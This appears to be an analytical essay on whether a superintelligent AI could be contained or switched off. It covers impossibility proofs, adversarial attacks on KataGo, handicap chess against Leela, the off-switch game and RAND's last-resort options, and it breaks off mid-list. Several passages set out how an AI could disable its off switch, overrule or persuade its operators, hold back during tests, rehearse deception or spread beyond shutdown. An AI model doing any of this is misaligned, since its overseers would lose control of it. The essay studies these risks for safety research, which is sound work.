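Chess on a real table is just as open. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win that don't depend on good moves, such as annoying the opponent, swapping pieces while nobody is looking, or bribing the referees. But a physical connection isn't always useful. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, for example, and no AI is likely to find a use for that.

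In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it. For example, someone in the eleventh century might think of cooling a house with river water. That person would have no reason to expect an air conditioner to work, even after seeing a sketch of one, because it depends on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew then.

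People disagree about how often a superintelligence would have such options, and *Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides. One argument that they would be common is that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth, even though the people of both were the same species, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the true laws of nature. Human psychology is also complicated and only partly understood, and the tricks already found for exploiting it were often surprising. On the other side, some domains are well understood. Chemists, for example, know enough to be confident that no clever method will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence that some imaginable powers, such as faster-than-light travel, are unattainable for anyone.

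*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) goes further and argues that human cognition, perhaps including human mathematics, is extraordinarily limited. If so, humans might not understand some plans even after a patient explanation. But it wouldn't follow that any of those plans would get an AI past a particular safeguard, just as physics that humans will never understand may be no help in opening a locked door.

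### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that AI is unpredictable. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

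1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The second line follows only if the person can predict *every* decision that matters early enough to act on it. Someone who can predict only a few decisions cannot copy the rest. In chess, when a king is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move with certainty without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. The title of Yampolskiy's 2020 journal version is more exact, since it refers to the impossibility of predicting "all actions" of a smarter agent.

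The third line assumes that two agents who make the same decisions are equally smart. Arbital's reader would probably object that a clerk could work through the program by hand and make the same decisions without understanding any of them. The objection is sound but matters little in practice, because the clerk would be far too slow.

Even if the proof succeeds, people can still predict the kinds of action a superintelligence would take. They may expect a misaligned AI to resist being turned off without knowing whether it will do so by copying itself, lying or recruiting an ally. Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance, and his paper quotes several people who tried to make them. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought economic rationality would make some behaviour of competing agents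 predictable. Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

People can also recognise some plans they could not have come up with. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but it is easy to check that 83 times 97 is correct. If dangerous plans were like this, a reviewer less intelligent than the AI could still reject them. But the reviewer would have to see the real plan, which a misaligned AI has good reason to hide, and know the facts that make it work, which are missing in the air conditioner example.

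Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100% safe. That wouldn't be alarming for most technologies, since aeroplanes aren't 100% safe either, but he thinks AI is different because people would have to control it permanently and would have no second chance. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a first critical try. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Yampolskiy's case from interviews, where he compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that guaranteeing it would mean writing the most complex software ever without any bugs, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more while the AI keeps modifying itself.

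This argument is about whether control can last, and it needs premises that the proof does not establish. Small risks add up over long periods. A control with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. But that figure assumes the yearly risk never falls, and the people or aligned AIs running the control might learn to reduce it.

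### The argument from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, makes a different case for impossibility, using a result that Turing and Alonzo Church proved. No general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. From this, the paper argues that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will harm people:

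1. Suppose that a checker could examine any program and say correctly whether it will ever do harm.
2. Take any harmless program and build a new one that runs it and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if the original program stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether the original stops.
4. No procedure can reveal that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

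*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusion. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers need to know about only one program at a time, and they regularly prove useful things about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its own work, but CSER replies that engineers could in principle build one that does not. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is much more pessimistic about control, quotes the proof and also notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs".

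CSER's reply seems right to me, but it shows only that a proof of safety is possible in principle. Developers train today's AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and it is very hard to prove anything important about what such a model will do. CSER also warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when those consequences are predictable in principle.

### Whether any lever could still work

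To decide the outcome by itself, a lever has to work against every strategy open to the AI, including ones that nobody has imagined. Three claims about this are easy to run together:

- **A lever exists:** there is some lever that defeats every strategy.
- **People can identify it:** there is some lever that people know defeats every strategy.
- **No lever exists:** for every lever, some strategy defeats it.

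People can't predict a superintelligence, so they can't check a lever against every strategy it might use. This counts heavily against the claim that they can identify a lever that works. But it doesn't show that some strategy would defeat the lever, which might work even if people can't confirm that it would.

People can sometimes know that every possible strategy will fail without having to list them. A chess program with only its king left cannot win, however clever it is, because the rules give it no way to deliver checkmate. A beginner can be sure of this without predicting a single move. In a real match, though, the program might be able to bribe the referee, and the beginner's proof doesn't cover that. People can be this certain only when they know they have identified every way the system can affect the world or be affected by it.

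In a rich domain, unpredictability gives some reason to doubt that a lever exists at all. Suppose there are 100 independent ways around a kill switch, and each has a 1% chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is about 37%. With 1,000 ways, it falls to about 0.004%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. In practice, a single physical barrier might block hundreds of routes at once, or a single oversight might open them. A pessimist can still reasonably say that a superintelligence would probably find a route that works, but that is a judgement about how many routes there are and how good they are, and the pessimist has to defend it case by case.

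Azulay quotes a researcher who doubts that any safeguard against superintelligence can be reliable, because it is so hard to reason about how a much smarter system could evade one's plans. The reply is that a weaker player can beat the chess engine Stockfish if it starts without its queen, and perhaps safeguards, such as tools for examining an AI's internal workings, could give humans a similar advantage. A player can indeed win this way without foreseeing the opponent's moves. But that player can see the whole board and knows how much a queen is worth, while nobody knows how much safeguards would be worth against a superintelligence.

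The objection is different when the proposed switch is itself a superintelligence. Those who say that humans cannot restrict a superintelligence's options may believe that one needs a superintelligent agent "to stop" a superintelligent agent, a phrase that *Option control* examines. The owners of such an AI would need to know that it has the right goals, but they would not have to predict its moves, just as Deep Blue's programmers did not have to predict its chess moves. Vingean uncertainty is therefore compatible with a pivotal act, but only if people can first establish that the AI is aligned. A 2015 MIRI technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Soares examines the related problem of how an AI could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

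Vinge's principle is a much weaker argument against measures that people take before a superintelligence exists, when their opponents are other people. It gives no special reason to think, for example, that a chip smuggler will outwit every customs officer.

This is a reason to prefer levers that people use early, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* adds that the tools for a crisis must be ready long before it. But early levers don't avoid the problem completely. Smugglers could get advice from AI systems that are not yet superintelligent but already think of things that officials don't. People would also have to recognise the last moment when they faced only human opponents.

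### Limits on what a superintelligence can predict

A superintelligence would also have trouble predicting events. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, demonstrates this with a simplified game of pinball. The player has to keep a ball bouncing among three disks for as long as possible. The board is flat and frictionless, and simple geometry determines the ball's path.

Suppose two balls set off in parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart, towards a disk of radius *R*. They hit it at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, so they bounce off in directions that differ by at least twice that angle. If the next disk is at least a distance *L* away, the balls will be at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart when they reach it. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. After 12 bounces,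 an initial uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Intelligence doesn't help much here, because the missing information is exactly where the ball started. On the same figures, a player who knows the ball's starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about four bounces. A machine a million times more precise would lose track after 12. Even better instruments would not help much, since quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring both the ball's position and its speed exactly.

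Physicists call systems like this chaotic. Weather is another example, and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a person precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, so this part of their case is much less secure than the pinball calculation.

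People's reactions to a powerful AI are also hard to predict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that such a system changes how everyone around it behaves, and that the past data AI systems learn from cannot show how people and other AIs will adapt to something that has never existed. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead it can predict, so an AI may not know how far to trust its own forecasts.

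These limits make it less likely that a superintelligence could carry out a long plan in which every step depends on the one before. But it may not need such a plan to win. AI Impacts points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp and wait for it to come back. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that leave little to chance, and correct them as it goes. If it needs one human accomplice, it doesn't have to know which of ten thousand people will agree. It also only has to do better than its human opponents, who face the same chaos with less information. Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of simple chaotic systems remain predictable, and that a superintelligence could predict them better than people can.

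### Safeguards that rest on physical limits

If some limits bind every possible agent, engineers might be able to build safeguards on them without having to predict what an AI will do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for RAND. They name three kinds of limit: how much any computer can calculate, what anyone can learn from a given piece of information, and how far anyone can manipulate the physical world. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

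In their main example, Alice sends Bob a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. They assume that AIvan becomes increasingly capable, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics, and that Alice and Bob add defences in response. Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and switch to stronger codes. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key, as long as the message, that they use only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the coded text equally well, so even an unlimited intelligence could not work out which one Alice sent.

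The one-time pad is a rare case in which people can know that a whole class of strategies will fail without imagining each one. But it protects only against an attacker who works from the coded text. AIvan could still look for a copy of the key or persuade Bob to read the message aloud.

This is the main complaint in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report. People have already beaten several of the safeguards the report recommends. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm got into systems that had no connection to an outside network. The commentary also objects that the repeated security reviews RAND calls for could take years, and that an AI might use new science to develop weapons that no code can protect against.

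According to the commentary, a more promising proposal is to make an attacker persuade several people before getting access to anything important. If each of five people has a 1 in 5 chance of giving in, and they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is 1 in 3,125. If any lie that fools one of them fools them all, the chance is still 1 in 5. The benefit therefore depends on how different the five people are and whether they can check the AI's story separately.

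Even a reliable safeguard of this sort would protect only one secret or one machine. The commentary raises the question of how anyone could do the same for nuclear weapons, food, water, power stations and self-driving cars at once. Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim for less than a master switch. They want to make an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed, so that defenders have time to respond, though the response would still have to work.

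## Experiments with games between unequal players

Games are the one setting in which weaker and stronger minds have competed many times under fixed rules. They provide quantitative evidence on two questions that the theory leaves open: how large an advantage a weaker player needs, and whether anyone can find a hidden weakness in a far stronger opponent. They can't show what a superintelligence would do in the world.

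### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. For a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With a rating gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can therefore expect to score about 9 with the 400-point gap and about 1 with the 800-point gap.

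The formula always gives the weaker player some chance, however large the gap, because its curve never reaches zero. This is not evidence that people would have even a small chance against a superintelligence.

### Handicap chess

A chess player "gives odds" by starting the game without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free program that chooses its moves with a neural network, has versions that give odds to human players on the chess website Lichess. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played an early version that started without a knight. He won six games, lost two and drew two. That December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played Leela at the same odds. He won one game, lost six and drew seven.

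According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the main difference was that the December version used a network trained specifically for odds games. In the games where each human had three minutes plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, this is a swing of about 430 points, though sixteen games are too few for a reliable figure. The handicap stayed the same while the program got better at playing with it. A safeguard could lose value in the same way, so testing it against an AI that has never practised getting round it may overstate how well it works.

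The specialised versions win by exploiting human errors. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but gains nothing from an opponent who chooses rock too often. Leela takes risks that a perfect opponent would punish, because people often don't. It also avoids equal exchanges of pieces, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

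Time matters almost as much as material. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion with a rating of 2473, played eight games against Leela at knight odds. He had an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela replied almost instantly. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that he won the match with two wins, one loss and five draws. In the same week Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8.5 to 0.5 at the same handicap with only three minutes plus two seconds a move.

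A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 gives a better measure. Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Under the Elo formula, that score of 0.71 implies a rating of 2321, about 155 points above the humans' average. In three-minute games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, also at rook odds, Leela performed at 2909. The extra rook was therefore worth nearly 600 rating points less to the humans in the fast games. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their skill, which would make the true difference somewhat smaller.

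Even experts overestimated how much the odds would help the human player. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, wrote in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that rook odds would be about right for Hikaru Nakamura at three minutes plus two seconds per move. Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, then lost that match 9.5 to 4.5. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says that Nakamura had earlier lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and was surprised that the rook didn't make more of a difference.

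In the latest result, from March 2026, Leela played without its queen while its opponent gave up only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the prize, by 20 points to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that earlier practice against the queen-odds version had helped him.

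The table gives the rating at which a human could expect an even score. The figure for full queen odds comes from a survey of games cited in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025). At this level, Lichess ratings run well above those of FIDE, the international chess federation, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Rating for an even score | Source |
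|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 min + 30 s a move | about 2600 (FIDE) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | about 2400 (FIDE) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | about 2900 (FIDE) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | about 2860 (Lichess) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, with Leela moving first | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2767 (Lichess) | Kaufman |

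The rating gap that each piece makes up for depends on Leela's rating without a handicap, which nobody can measure well because people so rarely score against it in equal games. If that rating is 3500, a player rated 2600 would expect about 0.006 points per equal game, and an extra knight would raise that to 0.5. On this assumption, a knight makes up for 900 rating points in slow chess and a rook for 1,100, but in three-minute games the rook makes up for only about 600.

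These figures may overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs Leela's results at larger handicaps, suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder handicap once they start winning, while those who keep losing stay interested. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, so they play worse than they would against a human.

A big enough handicap can let a beginner win. One commenter there, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter exchanged pieces until Leela had so few moves left that they could check each one for danger. Once the position was simple enough to search completely, the beginner did not have to outthink Leela. This is only one anecdote, but a safeguard would try to achieve the same thing by limiting an AI's options.

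### The hidden weakness in KataGo

A master switch might be a weakness that the stronger side doesn't know it has, unlike a handicap, which is an advantage everyone can see. The best example comes from Go. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

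The researchers played the adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could give this copy any position and see what it would play, but had no access to the numbers inside its network. The adversary began with random moves and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before later, stronger ones. As it improved, the researchers also let KataGo look further ahead.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, meaning without looking ahead. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained another adversary.

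The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. It won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. It still won 72% of games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions a move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

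The adversary was a bad Go player that amateurs could beat. Its 95.7% score against KataGo would correspond to an Elo rating about 540 points above KataGo's, but KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary. Ratings can't describe this cycle because they give each player a single number. Vingean uncertainty assumes that an onlooker can at least predict the winner, but anyone who predicted a KataGo win from its record would usually have been wrong.

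Wang and colleagues found that human experts could also learn the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. It took a machine search to find the weakness that the strategy exploits, though it was easy enough to understand afterward.

### Attempts to close it

A switch also has to keep working after the other side finds out about it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and attacked each with newly trained adversaries.

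KataGo's developer had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games against itself from positions with the dangerous ring. KataGo became good at beating the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 65% of its games against the network of December 2023, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 positions a move. In a separate attack that didn't involve rings, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking back what it needed. This attack won 91% of games at 512 positions a move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

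For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained an adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained on. The last adversary still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. A new adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, and training it took less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence.

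The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the weakness. The resulting program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

The newest network in these results is from May 2024, so they don't establish how a current version of KataGo would do. They do show a pattern that matters for a master switch. Each known attack stopped working well once KataGo had trained against it, but the general weakness lasted much longer because the researchers could look for another version of the attack.

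### What made the discovery possible

KataGo did not change while the adversary trained, and the researchers could make as many attempts against it as they could pay for. An adversary that starts from random moves loses almost every game at first, but those losses did no harm and gave it more data.

People could again have a frozen opponent, because a developer can store a copy of an AI model and run it as often as needed. The developer can also examine the model's inner workings, which Wang and colleagues did not allow themselves to do. But a stored copy would no longer match the opponent if the AI learned while it worked or designed its own successors. A weakness might survive into a successor, as the ring weakness did across several Go programs that had not faced a common attacker, but people would have to test the successor to be sure.

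Unlimited attempts are harder to get when testing whether a superintelligence could defeat a kill switch. Go researchers can simulate a game exactly because nothing outside the board affects it. A kill switch test would have to simulate the operators, the computer networks and everything else the superintelligence might use. A misaligned superintelligence might also recognise the test and hold back its best moves, which KataGo cannot do.

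The condition least likely to hold is that losing has no consequences. Even the attack with a 95.7% success rate failed about once in 23 games, which is an excellent result in research but would be a terrible risk on a first critical try.

An AI might benefit from these conditions more than people do. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that Leela's developers train it against Maia, a set of networks that imitate human chess players. Leela can therefore practise against fixed imitations of people as many times as needed before it plays a real person. A superintelligence could rehearse a deception in the same way if it had a good enough model of its operators, and human psychology changes far more slowly than KataGo did between training rounds.

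### What the board leaves out

Some differences between a game and the world make these results too favourable to people. Leela cannot put its missing knight back on the board, but an AI might remove a safeguard meant to restrain it. Leela also cannot bargain with Benjamin, threaten him or offer him a share of the prize. It waits for his move, and in Jerusalem the humans had far more time than the program. An AI that runs faster than its operators could act many times while they were still deciding.

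Other differences make the results too pessimistic. Chess players face Leela alone, whereas operators can work in teams, change the rules, or refuse to build the opponent at all. The players in the 2026 challenge also had no chess engine to advise them. With one, they would presumably have won easily at such a large handicap. The equivalent for humanity would be a powerful AI that people could trust to guard against the dangerous one. But, as with KataGo, a guard that is superhuman on average may still lose to an attacker that has found its weak spot.

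## Engineering studies and exercises on shutting down an AI

A kill switch is much more likely to work if the AI has no reason to interfere with it. Russell argues that almost any objective gives an AI a reason to interfere, but in 2016 he and three colleagues described a kind of AI that would do better by leaving the switch alone.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering some action and has three choices:

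- It can act at once without the person's consent, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person then either allows the action or presses the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person never makes a mistake, they will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot should wait.

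Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

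This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*). The two are equal if the person never makes a mistake (*e* = 0), and otherwise waiting is worse.

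Between these cases, suppose the robot in the example thinks its action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is at least a half. It should wait only while the person's error rate *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure would overrule a person who makes one mistake in fifty decisions.

This is discouraging in the case of a superintelligence, which might well judge most questions better than its operators. Overruling people would sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that was wrongly confident about what people want would do the same calculation and also conclude that it should overrule them.

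High stakes make the robot more cautious. Suppose the robot is still 99% sure of a gain of 10, but the remaining 1% is a loss of 1,000. The expected value of acting is slightly below zero, while that of waiting for the person who errs once in fifty decisions is about 9.5. People may also be more reliable when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model of human error.

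A robot with too little confidence does little useful work, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. For the same reason, developers who compete on usefulness would have some incentive to build confident systems.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision about the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn more from that source and then decide. *The Off-Switch Game* covers only a few patterns of belief and human error, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds new incentives to disable the switch when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. For example, an AI that runs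 a building might detect a gas leak on a sensor that the manager can't read. If it tries to evacuate the building, a sensible manager might stop it because the evacuation looks like a malfunction.

The off-switch game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. An AI with some other goal would have no reason to treat the person's decision as information about what it should do. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them, including a model that Hinton described in SlashGear's *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast' If It Gets Smarter*. The game suggests how developers could build an AI that accepts shutdown, but not how to stop one that was built differently.

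### Where the AI is running

Even an AI that doesn't resist is harder to stop the further its activity has spread. In September 2026 the news agency AFP asked several computer scientists whether anyone can switch off AI. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto explains that an AI agent, a program that can carry out a series of tasks by itself, is harder to stop once it can act beyond the environment where it started. Boursorama's *Environnement confiné, "kill switch", conséquences* describes three levels of difficulty that Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales distinguishes.

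A model is easiest to shut down when it runs only on machines its operator controls. The operator can cut off its computing power, and Abbass thinks an emergency stop is feasible in practice as well as in theory.

An agent with permission to use other software, files or machines is harder to stop, because some of the actions it started may continue without it. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's purchasing has placed forty orders and scheduled a payment for midnight. If the firm turns the agent off at eleven, the payment will still go out unless somebody knows about it and cancels it. To stop everything the agent started, the firm needs a reliable record of its actions and cooperation from the owners of the other systems.

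The hardest case is an AI that has spread across many systems. Abbass thinks the task is then more to work out which parts to cut first than to switch it off. Papernot gives the example of an AI that spreads a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. Defenders would have to interrupt the copies on every device at once. If they removed 99.9% of 10,000 copies, ten would remain, and any of those could start spreading again. Thierry Poibeau, of France's National Centre for Scientific Research, compares this to a computer virus. He also points out that nobody controls AI as a whole, because so many companies around the world run it.

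These levels depend more on an AI's location and permissions than on its intelligence. A mediocre program with thousands of copies may be harder to stop than a brilliant one on a single server. But a capable AI might be able to move from the easiest level to the hardest without permission, so operators who wait for clear evidence of danger may lose the chance to use the simple switch. Vermeer told Hall that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

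### The people in charge of the switch

Even a switch that works perfectly depends on people being willing to use it. Hinton told CNN that kill switches won't work in the long run because a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than people and could talk those in charge out of using them, Business Today reports. He made the remark in September 2026, the same week a senator failed to fast-track a shutdown bill, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

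His objection exposes a gap in the off-switch game. In the game, the robot benefits from waiting because the person's decision contains information about what is good for them. If an AI can talk the person into either decision, it learns nothing from the decision, but it also has nothing to lose by leaving the switch in place. An AI might therefore pass every test of whether it tampers with its off switch even though the switch gives people no protection.

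Operators could limit what the AI can say to the people in charge. But those people need evidence to decide, and much of it may come from the AI. Another option is to let any one of five people pull the switch. If the AI can persuade each of them not to pull it nine times out of ten, and they decide independently, it will persuade all five only 59% of the time. However, five people are also more likely than one to shut down a harmless system by mistake.

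No experiment on a superintelligence supports Hinton's forecast. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports an interview in which he also said that nobody "really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years. He doesn't expect people to keep control by outthinking the AI, and has argued that developers should instead build in something like "maternal instincts". Like the proposal of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this would rely on the AI's concern for people, so neither approach would help much if developers got its goals wrong.

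People may also decide against shutting down an AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Papernot told AFP that as more institutions and businesses adopt AI, cutting off its computing power will also stop legitimate services, which hospitals and public administrations may depend on. He calls the costs "enormous". He also expects it to become harder to tell a harmful AI from a harmless one, and so to know what to turn off. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks this growing dependence is a more concrete risk than an AI with a will of its own.

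Suppose each shutdown costs a company $50 million and one alarm in twenty is genuine. If the company stops the system at every alarm, it will spend $1 billion for each real incident it catches. That might be worth it if the incident would have been a catastrophe, but the company pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. Vermeer told Hall that incentives discourage using a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. Kahana thinks that companies have "no prayer" without the right policies and that they need to decide in advance how they will respond.

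### RAND's three last resorts

If nobody stops an AI locally and it spreads around the world, governments might consider much more destructive measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three for RAND. He assumes that the AI is already global, or soon will be, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the United States government. He chose measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

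The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that would induce high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb doesn't make the pulse much stronger.

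Buildings would block much of the pulse. Metal walls without windows reduce the field about tenfold, so the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large computing centres would shield them especially well. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, but that would cut off electricity to everyone else as well as the AI.

One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes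 that the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres the AI is using, cutting their power would do far less harm.

A global internet shutdown is meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** The internet consists of many networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the large networks at its core all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
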